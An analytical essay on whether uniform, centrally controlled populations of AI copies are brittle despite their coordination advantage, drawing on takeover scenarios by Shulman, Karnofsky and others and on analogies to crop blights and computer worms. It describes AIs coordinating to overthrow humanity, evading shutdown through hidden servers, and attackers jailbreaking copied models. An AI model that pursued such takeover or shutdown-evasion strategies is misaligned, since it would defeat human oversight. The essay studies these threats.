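# Whether the Brittleness of Uniform, Centralised AI Systems Offsets Their Advantage in Order

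## The claim that order wins, and the objection to it

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) uses the term for both uploads and artificial general intelligences (AGIs). Uploads, or emulations, are software models of particular human brains. Engineers design AGIs by other means, and these may bear little resemblance to a human mind. Like any program, a digital mind could run in many copies, and its owner could pause it, store it and restart it from the stored version.

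Copies of one AI mind could share goals, information and instructions, and act as one, more fully than any human army or company has managed. Since about 2010, several writers have argued that a side with that much order would defeat humans in a conflict, perhaps even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. The objection is that the same order makes a side brittle, meaning that it works well under the conditions its makers expected but fails widely and suddenly under some others, especially hostile ones. Copies share every flaw, one update reaches them all, and an enemy can destroy a command centre. Nobody seems to have published this objection as a whole, but its parts appear in separate literatures, and some appear even in the work of people who argue that order wins.

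Copies of one model already work in large teams. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the AI company Anthropic had its model Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) for eight days to build a prototype operating system. In another project, 1,000 Fable agents took 30 hours to turn a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These projects show that copies can cooperate, but they give little evidence about whether copies could fight, because people set the goals and nobody was trying to stop the work.

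### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made a detailed early version of the claim. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. His argument starts from productivity. A person's output varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so an operator who regularly saves an emulation's state can pick out the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the operator starts a fresh copy from that moment, lets it finish, and deletes it. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take under an hour or so. It would also require an enormous number of deletions, which members of a superorganism would accept but an emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

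Much the same procedure produces loyalty. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and dispositions, so what its owners learn from testing some copies holds at first for the rest. They can test these copies exhaustively, put them in staged situations and inspect the running software directly. Copies may still drift apart as their experiences differ. Shulman's answer is that each copy consents to deletion after a limited time, before its values can change, and a fresh copy of the tested state replaces it.

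A mind might consent to this if it didn't consider deletion a great loss, and some people already hold views on which it isn't. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity. On such a view, deleting today's copy and replacing it with last night's is about as bad as forgetting an evening out. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of the philosophers who responded accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. As Shulman points out, the survey asked about successors, and a copy running alongside you is a different case. Others might think of deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier does for a country.

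Shulman's argument doesn't require many such minds at the start, because he expects competition to multiply them. If anyone can copy a skilled worker, wages fall until they barely cover the rent on the computer that runs the copy, and a lineage that is even modestly more productive can then outbid the rest for hardware. States face the same pressure, because in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a country that allows superorganisms could soon gain military superiority over one that bans them.

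The argument concludes with a government whose rulers could copy saved states billions of times to staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". They could have one such copy for each of the other residents. Shulman notes that this apparatus could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarianism equally well.

He illustrates the military advantage with two powers that each hold weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but the retaliation kills 90% of the striker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants are self-concerned individuals, this is a disaster, because each faces a 90% chance of death. If they are copies in a superorganism, the survivors build new hardware from the spoils, fill it with fresh copies, and regard the losses as no worse than an ordinary week's deletions. The threat of retaliation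 would therefore deter the individuals but not the copies.

The recovery need not take long. A population that has fallen to a tenth of its size needs about 3.3 doublings to recover (2 to the power 3.3 is roughly 10). If it doubles every three weeks, in line with the growth rates Shulman has in mind, it is back to its original size in about ten weeks.

But the example covers only a loss of quantity. It makes no difference which copies the bombs destroy, because any surviving copy or stored file contains nearly everything the lost ones had. If the enemy instead finds a fault in the saved state itself, the survivors and their replacements all share it, and ten weeks of regrowth yield ten times as many faulty soldiers. Shulman's reasons for thinking that copies could easily recover from bombing don't apply to a shared fault, and the brittleness objection starts from that case.

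His paper is speculative throughout, and he calls it "a very brief sketch". It relies on a technology judged feasible by mid-century in a roadmap of the time, and on guesses about what emulations would tolerate. He worded his later work with the philosopher Nick Bostrom more carefully. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that some superorganisms, depending on their motives, may have an advantage in war because they are unconcerned with individual casualties, so long as the superorganism can eventually recover. The economist Robin Hanson doubts even the link between shared values and order, and argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination.

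Sotala explains the advantage with a problem from economics. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people struggle to secure things that benefit everyone, because each member's contribution is negligible and each would rather let the others contribute. Copies built without self-interest would not be tempted to do this, and their group would need no effort to catch defectors. Sotala calls this "perfect co-operation" but leaves open how far anyone could achieve it, since it depends on minds being easy enough to understand and modify.

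### Numbers and firms

Emulations may never arrive, or may arrive long after other kinds of AI. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, makes a case that doesn't depend on emulation or superhuman intelligence. It is based on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky supposes that a human-level system takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing used for training would then be enough to run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. So whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and increase their number to billions.

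The sums come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates when there will be enough computing power for transformative AI, and Karnofsky treats them as simplified illustrations. He assumes order rather than arguing for it. His scenario begins with AI systems that, "for some weird reason", coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and he says little about how they would coordinate beyond a footnote noting that they could email each other. He also calls the appendix on how they would avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative".

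Karnofsky's 300 million workers are all copies of one system, since his arithmetic only works if a single training run produces them all. Anyone who uses his numbers therefore accepts a uniform population, at least at the beginning. He also concedes that if the AIs' plot became obvious too soon, humans could drastically cut their numbers by attacking or shutting down the few areas that hold most of the servers. In his reply, the AIs first make themselves less centralised by acquiring an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safely, and perhaps many of them, some hidden on machines that people believed they were using for their own purposes.

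Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, applies the claim to business. Companies have a principal-agent problem because the people they hire have their own aims and act on them when the boss isn't looking. Patel imagines Google with its 30,000 middle managers replaced by copies of one AI chief executive, and writes that the principal-agent problem disappears inside such a firm. A human chief executive cannot oversee 200,000 employees, but the AI's attention is limited only by the number of chips it runs on, so its copies could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation according to one vision. A central "mega" version would send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learned.

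Wei Dai made an earlier version of this point in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Dai argues that companies stop growing at a certain size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all the workers were AGIs aligned to the chief executive, almost all the coordination costs that stem from differing values would disappear, and the company could keep growing. Dai extends the argument to states, suggesting that a country might nationalise its whole economy and put it under one AGI to out-compete countries that did not.

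Patel gives his own picture a 25% chance of being roughly right, and says that it is not about emulations of existing people. In his account, the unity does not extend beyond the firm. The conflict of interest between the AI managers, who know everything, and the outside shareholders, who know almost nothing, gets worse, and he thinks the firm would still need markets to correct its plans. He and Dai also describe the removal of disagreement, but copies that all want the same thing can still all be wrong about the same thing, and their company no longer has a dissenting employee who might notice the mistake.

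### The objection, premise by premise

To defeat the claim that order wins, the objection needs all of the following:

1. The copies share flaws.
2. An opponent can find one of these flaws.
3. The opponent can use the flaw before the AI side repairs it.
4. The loss is large enough to decide the conflict.
5. The human side is less exposed to a blow of the same kind.

Researchers who study today's systems already worry about shared flaws. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) predicts that a small number of similar models will power many AI agents, and warns that these agents will then share failure modes, security holes and biases. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when people treat agreement among such agents as independent confirmation. If ten agents all run on the same model, their agreement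 may be little better as evidence than one agent's answer.

Bostrom and Shulman themselves supply the objection's best argument that an enemy could find a flaw. They note that exact copies would let someone experiment on a digital mind to identify its psychological weak points, perfect an attack, and then apply it to "an entire copy clan". This is Shulman's loyalty test run by an attacker. What a trial reveals about one copy holds for all of them, so the million trials that let an owner certify an army would also let an enemy with one stolen copy look for an input that would turn the whole army against its owner. The owner can search first and fix any flaws they find, but whether that is enough depends on how many flaws there are to find.

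Current models have plenty of such flaws. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do what its makers trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a very broad range of requests. In a June 2026 statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible at present for any company, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. By then the company, experts from two governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. A flaw can be almost certain to exist and still be hard to find, which matters a good deal if the search has to happen during a war.

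The same statement shows why the premise about repair is hard to establish. Anthropic planned to make jailbreaks narrow or costly, and to monitor use of the model closely enough to detect successful attacks and stop them quickly. A company that sees all the traffic and controls all the copies is well placed to do this. An AI side with a single command would have the same advantage, unless the attacker took control of the monitoring or the repairs.

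In Shulman's example, the copies lose nine-tenths of their number and carry on, so even a very large loss need not be decisive. An attack that disabled 90% of an AI side for an afternoon would achieve less than the bombs in his example did. To be decisive, it would have to spoil the saved states as well as the running copies, or give humans enough time to do something irreversible. Bostrom and Shulman describe one such possibility. Killing a human population wrecks a country's economy, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds and leaves the hardware intact takes over what that hardware produces, so the copies would have no spoils from which to rebuild. They add that attacks on digital societies may tend to be one-to-many, and that much of the expected damage could come from rare events with very large consequences.

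The objection depends partly on how exposed humans are to shared failures. People differ from one another far more than copies of an AI do, but their power grids, banks and telephones run on widely shared software. Even if the AI side is brittle, it might still be less brittle than the human side.

Moderate doubts about each premise add up because the argument needs all of them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is about 33%. The premises are probably not independent, since a flaw that takes years to find is also likely to be one that few people know how to repair, so the figure only illustrates how demanding the full objection is. A more modest version of the objection is that brittleness narrows the advantage of order, which requires only that the loss in premise 4 be serious.

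### Homogeneity and centralisation

The objection treats two properties of the AI side as one. Homogeneity, or monoculture, means that many members of a population share a design, and so share its strengths and flaws. Centralisation means that decisions, updates or resources pass through one or a few points. Hammond and colleagues distinguish the two in today's AI agents. They describe the few underlying models as critical nodes in the network, and say separately that the agents' failures are correlated because the agents built on those models are alike.

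The premise that copies share flaws concerns only homogeneity. Whether the opponent can act before the repair depends mostly on centralisation, which could help either side, because the channel that delivers a patch to every copy in an hour could deliver sabotage just as quickly. The size of the loss depends on both properties. The premise about finding a flaw concerns the opponent's skill, though homogeneity raises the reward for finding one, and the premise about human exposure concerns how homogeneous and centralised human society is. The objection can also be made without a shared flaw. If the first premise is replaced with "the AI side depends on a few points", the opponent needs only to find and destroy those points, and designing the copies perfectly would not protect against that.

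A population can have either property without the other:

| | Same design throughout | Mixed designs |
|---|---|---|
| **Centralised** | One company's model, served from its own data centres. One flaw affects every copy, and one switch turns them all off. | A mixed fleet under one command. A flaw in one design spares the others, but the command remains a target. |
| **Dispersed** | Identical open-weight copies run by strangers. One flaw affects every copy, but nobody can switch them all off or repair them all. | Many designs with many owners. Neither a single flaw nor a single strike reaches everyone. |

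Anthropic's models provided an example of the top left cell in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered that all foreign nationals be barred from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic believed that a reported jailbreak had prompted the order. The order covered only foreigners, but to comply with it Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its less powerful models stayed available (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The models went down because of one letter to one company, not because an attacker exploited the reported flaw, so the case is good evidence about centralisation but poor evidence about shared flaws.

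Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download, belong in the bottom left. Willison's site lists an article from November 2026 about running one of them, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. Instructing the developer to delete the model would not remove that copy, and a patch would reach it only if he installed it. Sameness of design is also not the same as order, since two strangers' copies of Qwen have the same weaknesses but may work against each other.

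The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a small example of a mixed fleet under one command. Anthropic suggested that customers use the expensive Fable 5 as a planner that hands tasks to workers running the cheaper Sonnet 5, which kept 96% of Fable 5's performance on a web research test at 46% of the cost. Both models come from the same maker, so the mixture may be less diverse than it looks. Buying from several makers might not fix that either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which models from different providers chose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and concludes that counting providers may overstate a group's diversity.

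The writers who expect order to win do not all put the AI side in the same cell. Patel's firm belongs at the top left because a single central mind sets its vision. Shulman's superorganism needs common goals and a common saved state, but it could be much less centralised. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an organisation of selfless agents with the same goal could spread over many countries and withstand the actions of any single state. That would protect it from a strike on its headquarters but leave it just as vulnerable to a flaw in the saved state. Order may not require copies at all. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs with different designs might inspect each other's minds to check that they are trustworthy, or jointly build a successor that represents them both.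 AIs that kept their separate designs and could trust each other in this way could still act together, but would not necessarily share the same flaws.

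## How sameness turns one flaw into a general failure

Suppose one side in a conflict runs 100 systems, and in any given month an enemy has a 1% chance of finding a fatal flaw in each. If all 100 share a design, they share the flaw. In 99 months out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other month all 100 fall. If the designs have nothing in common, the enemy may break one of them while the rest carry on. Either way the side loses one system a month on average, but the risks look very different:

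| In one month | 100 identical systems | 100 unrelated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 1% | 63% |
| Chance of losing more than half | 1% | less than 1 in 10^73 |

The 63% comes from the chance that all 100 unrelated systems survive, which is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%.

Whether sameness is bad therefore depends on how the number of systems lost affects the side. If it can keep fighting as long as it keeps a majority, unrelated designs make it almost certain to survive the month, while identical ones leave it with a 1% chance of total defeat. If a single loss would be fatal, perhaps because every system holds the same secret, identical designs are much safer. If the harm grows in proportion to the number lost, the expected harm is the same for both. The brittleness objection requires a loss large enough to decide the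 conflict, and sameness does the most damage in that case.

Engineers call the loss of many parts from one cause a common-mode failure. Adding copies would not change the 1%, even with the 300 million in Karnofsky's example.

The equal averages in the table depend on how much work the enemy does. To put each of 100 unrelated designs at a 1% risk, the enemy has to study all 100, whereas one study of a shared design puts every copy at risk. Suppose the enemy can make only 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success. If it makes one attempt on each of 100 unrelated designs, it breaks one system on average. If it makes all 100 attempts on a shared design, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and because one success breaks all 100 copies, the average loss is 63 systems. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. A hundred variations on one idea may all fail for the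 same reason, in which case their combined chance of success is little higher than that of a single attempt.

The defender can concentrate its efforts too. If it puts all its testing into one design and cuts the enemy's chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only about 1%. So the uniform side might still have the advantage if it can find and fix flaws faster than its enemy can find and use them.

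Diversity is also less of an advantage in a long war than it appears from the table. If neither side in the first example can repair or replace what it loses, then after 100 months each of the unrelated systems has a 63% chance of having fallen, and the diverse side has almost certainly lost most of its systems. The uniform side has a 37% chance of being untouched. But the diverse side gets some warning, because it loses its systems a few at a time and can study the early losses before the later ones happen.

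### The epidemic threshold

So far the attacker has had to reach every system itself. An infection does part of that work, because each victim passes it on. Its spread depends on how many new cases each case causes, on average, at the start of an outbreak. The infection grows if that number is above one, which is called the epidemic threshold, and dies out after a few cases if it is below one.

Suppose each case of an infection causes five more in a uniform population, so that one case leads to 5, then 25, then 125. Now suppose the population is split into six equal types, and an infection suited to one type can't infect the others. Each case meets as many individuals as before, but only one in six is of the right type, so it causes 5/6 of a new case on average. Each generation is then smaller than the last, and the whole outbreak averages six cases, counting the first. In general, if each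 case would cause R new ones in a uniform population, splitting it into k equal types reduces that to R/k, and the infection dies out if k is larger than R. With only two types, each case would still cause 2.5 more, and the epidemic would continue to grow.

This is a much stronger result than the one in the table. There, variety turned one large loss into many small ones. Here it can prevent most of the losses altogether, but only under several assumptions:

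- The types are thoroughly mixed. If each type lives in its own block, the infection spreads through that block at the old rate of five and may take all of it, though it stops at a sixth of the population.
- No infection can cross between types. One that could infect two of the six would cause 5 × 2/6, or about 1.7, new cases each time, and would spread.
- Each case is infectious for a limited time. A compromised computer that nobody cleans can go on looking for victims indefinitely, so making victims rarer slows the infection without stopping it.

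### Corn and rice

The best-known example of a uniform crop failing is the southern corn leaf blight of 1970. To produce hybrid seed, American companies had to stop some corn plants from pollinating themselves, which they did by removing the tassels by hand. In the 1960s they switched to plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which produce no working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and seeds inherit it from the mother plant. According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, 85 to 90% of the corn that farmers grew in 1970 contained this cytoplasm. When the companies adopted it, nobody knew that it made corn unusually susceptible to a new race of the blight fungus, which had been a minor pest until then.

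The new race appeared in scattered fields in the Midwest in 1969. It spread through the Southeast between February and June 1970. Wind carried its spores north into the Corn Belt, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Blight and drought together left the national crop about 700 million bushels, or 15%, below the forecast of 4.8 billion, and some fields were nearly a total loss.

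AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recalls that in the spring of 1970 the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that the cytoplasm of corn hybrids was essentially uniform, even though breeders had given them genetic variety by using many different inbred lines. Counting varieties would not have revealed this uniformity. An earlier warning had come from the Philippines, where scientists found the mutation in 1961 (Bruns, 2017, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*).

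Still, the shared flaw made the disaster possible but didn't determine its size. Almost the entire crop was susceptible, yet it lost only about a seventh of its yield. Bauer explains that an epidemic needs a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and suitable weather, and that this one wouldn't have happened if any of the three had been missing. Drought in the western Corn Belt held the fungus back there, and many infected plants still produced some grain.

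Yields recovered quickly, and in 1971 they were the highest on record. Farmers had planted more of the resistant seed with normal cytoplasm than anyone had expected, but Bauer gives most of the credit to the weather. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool July and August slowed the fungus. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, a later review, disputes the usual account that plant breeders blundered. It calls the epidemic an unlucky result of a useful technology and credits public research with ending it after a single season. But researchers could recommend resistant seed only because some of it still existed. A side that had deleted every AI design except its best one would have no such replacement.

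We can't tell from one bad year how much of the damage uniformity caused, because there was no varied national crop to compare it with. An experiment reported in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu and colleagues, 2000) comes closer to measuring the effect. The researchers worked with farmers in China's Yunnan Province to plant mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, keeping some single-variety plots as controls. The farmers interplanted glutinous rice, a valuable type that catches blast easily, with resistant hybrid rice. Rice blast, the main disease there, is also caused by a fungus. It was 94% less severe on the susceptible varieties in the mixtures than in the control plots, and those varieties yielded 89% more. By the end of the second year the farmers had stopped using fungicides.

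The susceptible plants did better because of their neighbours, not because they had become more resistant. The threshold argument predicts this when most of the spores that leave a sick plant land on one they can't infect. According to a summary of the trial on ECHOcommunity, a site for agricultural development workers, the taller glutinous plants may also have benefited from catching more light in the mixed fields, and not every combination of varieties controlled the disease.

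Later work on blast shows that the benefit of mixing depends heavily on infections not crossing between types. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests that blast fell in Yunnan partly because the glutinous and hybrid rice belonged to different subspecies, each with its own specialised fungus that did poorly on the other. Mixing two close relatives might have achieved less. A fungus might also evolve to infect both types. *The variety mixture strategy assessed in a G × G experiment*, a laboratory study of two rice varieties, found that mixing them should work in principle, but left open whether such a fungus would emerge.

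*Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how Niigata, Japan, controlled blast, a fungal disease, with a version of the popular Koshihikari rice made up of several lines. The lines differ in their resistance to blast but share the eating quality that customers pay for. Farmers planted this rice on 94,000 hectares in 2005, and the programme's managers adjusted the proportions of the lines as they tracked which races of the fungus were present. A population can therefore perform uniformly and still vary in its vulnerabilities, provided that somebody keeps tracking the threats to it.

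### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software SQL Server. A security researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had already released a patch. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

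They measured this by monitoring traffic to several networks, including an unused one where nearly all traffic had to come from random scanning. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because errors in the worm's random number generator kept many infected machines from ever contacting the monitored networks.

The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted in a single packet, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses without waiting for replies. Early on, each machine sent about 4,000 copies a second on average. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and if 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, one packet in 57,000 reached one of them. Each infected machine would infect another about every 14 seconds, which implies that the number of infections doubled about every ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer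 Worm*, an earlier report by the same team, gives a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Code Red, a worm from 2001, took 37 minutes to double.

Slammer didn't need to guess anything about its targets, since every unpatched copy of the software had the same flaw in the same place. If the vulnerable machines had been split evenly among six types of database, and Slammer could infect only one, the number of infected machines would have doubled about once a minute, and the worm would have taken over most of its 12,500 possible victims in less than 20 minutes. Variety would have saved five-sixths of the machines, but it wouldn't have pushed the worm below the epidemic threshold, because nobody was cleaning infected machines that quickly. Moore and colleagues concluded that fast worms make rarer software worth attacking, since a worm like Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines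 in under an hour.

Within an hour many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic, but by then it had infected almost every computer it could. Slammer carried no destructive instructions. Most of the damage came from the volume of its traffic, which cut off networks, put some cash machines out of action and led airlines to cancel flights. The traffic also disrupted many computers that didn't have the flaw but shared a connection with computers that did, so their different design didn't protect them.

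### The argument over Windows

Eight months after Slammer, seven security specialists used it in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) as evidence that society depended too heavily on one company's software. They cited estimates that Microsoft Windows had 94 to 97% of the personal computer market. The report's publisher, a trade association, had supported the antitrust case against Microsoft, but said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

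They distinguished two ways an attack could threaten a whole society. It could hit something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls. They thought experts could defend such targets because they were few and their locations were known. An attack could also cascade, spreading from machine to machine because nearly all of them have the same weaknesses. Backups work well against random breakdowns but poorly against cascades. The only protection they saw was to use more than one kind of system, and they proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or a critical industry.

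*CyberInsecurity* claimed that this cap would make the risk of monoculture moot, which is hard to reconcile with the threshold. Halving the number of suitable targets halves the number of new cases each case causes, which stops only infections where each case was causing fewer than two. With half as many targets, Slammer would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5. The paper also mentions the Nimda worm, which could spread through any of five vulnerabilities. An attacker who combines flaws like this could include one for each of the two permitted systems.

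Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later listed several flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He points out that a species gets its genetic diversity from millions of different genomes, while a company that wants variety can buy perhaps two operating systems, which is little better than having one. Running both also costs more money and requires more expertise. He thinks a single system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff, which is the same trade as cutting the chance per attempt from 1% to 0.01%.

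The most careful reply to the 2003 warning came from two computer scientists at Cornell, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (no relation to Schneier, despite the similar name). The US Air Force had decided that all its new desktop computers should run virtually the same software, and in October 2007 it had a workshop of experts consider the risks. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), sorts attacks by who introduced the weakness:

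| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of using identical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes by the people who set up and run the machine | Safer, because experts can get one setup right |
| Technology | Errors in the software itself | More dangerous, because every machine has the same error |
| Trust | Machines that trust each other too readily | Safer, because a mixed group offers more ways in |

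Birman and Schneider expected configuration attacks to be the most common at the time because these were the easiest, but had no data to confirm it. They therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead, but predicted that attackers would then turn to the software itself and that the Air Force would need a defence against this.

Their answer was artificial diversity. Before a program runs, an automatic tool shuffles details that don't affect what it does, such as where it stores things in memory. An attack that relies on finding something at a particular location then fails on most machines. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) concludes that a monoculture with this kind of automated diversity is a sensible defence. The defence is incomplete, because the shuffling often turns a takeover into a crash. This helps if the attacker wanted secrets, but not if the attacker wanted the machines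 to stop working, and the workshop report notes that working machines are crucial in combat.

Trust attacks belong in the row of the first table where unrelated designs do worse. If machines in a network trust each other, an attacker who gets into one can use it to reach the rest. With 100 different designs, the attacker has 100 different chances to get in, and the 63% chance of at least one success becomes the chance of losing the whole network. A society of digital minds is well ordered partly because its members trust each other's messages and instructions. Giving them different designs while leaving that trust in place could make them easier to defeat.

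Artificial diversity may also be a weaker defence for AI copies than for desktop computers. Birman and Schneider warn that it can't stop attacks that exploit an interface's intended behaviour rather than the program's internal workings. A jailbreak seems closer to an interface attack, because it is an ordinary input that the model interprets. Every copy that interprets language the same way will respond to it similarly, wherever its weights sit in memory.

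The farming comparison leaves out another advantage of identical systems. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, in *Application Communities*, propose that copies of one program should jointly monitor themselves for attacks and notify the whole group when any of them detects one. Because the copies are alike, a warning from one is useful to all of them, whereas a mixed group would first have to work out which members it applied to. The warning has to arrive before the attack, however. If a group took ten minutes to respond to a worm as fast as Slammer, few of its members would still be uninfected.

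### Rivals that specialise

The opening example used the same 1% for both sides, but a common design may attract more attacks than a rare one. According to *Freedom to Tinker* (2004), a technology policy blog, popular software suffers more infections because it is a more attractive target and because a worm's next attempt is more likely to land on a machine it can infect. The blog called the combined effect the "monoculture penalty".

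The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a more general version of the first point in a talk given in December 2025 and published the following month. He asks whether competition among vast numbers of AIs would leave only one kind, a perfect competitor that displaces everything else. He doubts it because plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that offers few separate niches, yet they are enormously varied. He attributes this to frequency-dependent selection, which means that how well a type does depends on how common it is. As one species spreads, every other species has more to gain from getting better at countering it, so its advantage shrinks and species with unrelated strategies do relatively well.

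The corn blight fits this pattern. One race of the fungus did especially well on corn with a particular kind of cytoplasm. That was little advantage while the cytoplasm was rare, but a great one once nearly every field from Florida to Minnesota contained it.

But Millidge's mechanism needs conditions that a war between AIs and people, which he doesn't discuss, might not provide. There have to be many varied rivals, and those that find a good counter have to survive long enough to spread it. Human armies and security teams learn more slowly than a fungus, which goes through many generations in a summer, although they can search for a counter on purpose instead of relying on chance. If the dominant side wins in a week, its rivals won't have time to specialise against it.

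He also gives the opposite argument in the same talk. Like Patel and Dai, he suggests that an AI working through exact copies of itself could avoid the coordination problems that limit human organisations. He thinks such a mind might keep growing until no rivals were left, and that this would probably be permanent. Frequency-dependent selection could not operate without rivals. He sees a big gap between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody, and specialised rivals matter only while the leading side is in that gap.

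### A defence of monoculture

The argument so far relies on comparisons with crops and computers, which can mislead. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a quick analogy with agriculture shouldn't persuade anyone that uniform decision-making is bad. They focus mainly on hiring, where critics worry that if every employer screens applicants with the same algorithm, the people it rejects will never find work.

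They reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person, in turn, two are hired and one isn't, whether or not the firms share a ranking. When the firms share one, and every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of coming last and going without a job. When the firms use separate rankings, any given candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one in three. They extend the point to lending and college admissions, where money and places are also limited.

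This defence doesn't carry over to a conflict. It works because a candidate whom the algorithm rejects leaves a vacancy that someone else fills. An attack that defeats one copy of an AI doesn't spare another copy in exchange, and the number of defeats isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the result changes without such limits. Their example is film awards, where nothing prevents every jury from choosing the same actor, and a shared ranking would exclude more people.

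They take more seriously a different objection, that a uniform group has less information. They discuss a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, the founding theory of algorithmic monoculture. In the model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each can use its own algorithm, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a shared one that is more accurate than either. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under plausible assumptions, the shared algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. This is because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistakes when it uses the shared ranking instead of making an independent judgement with its own.

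The result bears on Shulman's procedure of saving an emulation at its best moment and copying only that saved version. Choosing the best individual each time doesn't guarantee the best group, even without an enemy. But the effect in the model is modest and appears only under particular conditions.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration most compelling. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start and everyone sees the same record, everyone may abandon it for good. If several groups keep separate records, one of them is more likely to stay with it and discover its value. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single group more often fails to identify the better option than separate groups do. One remedy is to make some people try options that look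 worse, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical, because nobody wants to buy an inferior car to inform future buyers. Selfless copies would not have this reluctance, so a superorganism could order some of its members to experiment. On this point, the order that Shulman describes would partly offset the disadvantage of sameness.

Their other remedy is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgements of many different ones. When they simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, the ensemble chose better people than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

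The closest thing to an attacker they consider is an applicant who games the system, raising a score without becoming a better candidate. One algorithm used everywhere offers "one big target". They answer that people can game separate algorithms too, by picking one firm and learning its weaknesses. That is a fair answer for an applicant, who needs only one job, but it is much less reassuring about an enemy who needs to defeat most of the copies. Such an enemy would achieve almost nothing by breaking one design in a hundred, but could defeat every copy by breaking a design they all share.

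The ensemble is more useful here. If every copy combined several different models to make each decision, an input that fooled one model might not change the outcome. But every copy would then have to run several models instead of one, and an input that fooled the combination would still fool every copy.

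## Do AI models share the same weaknesses?

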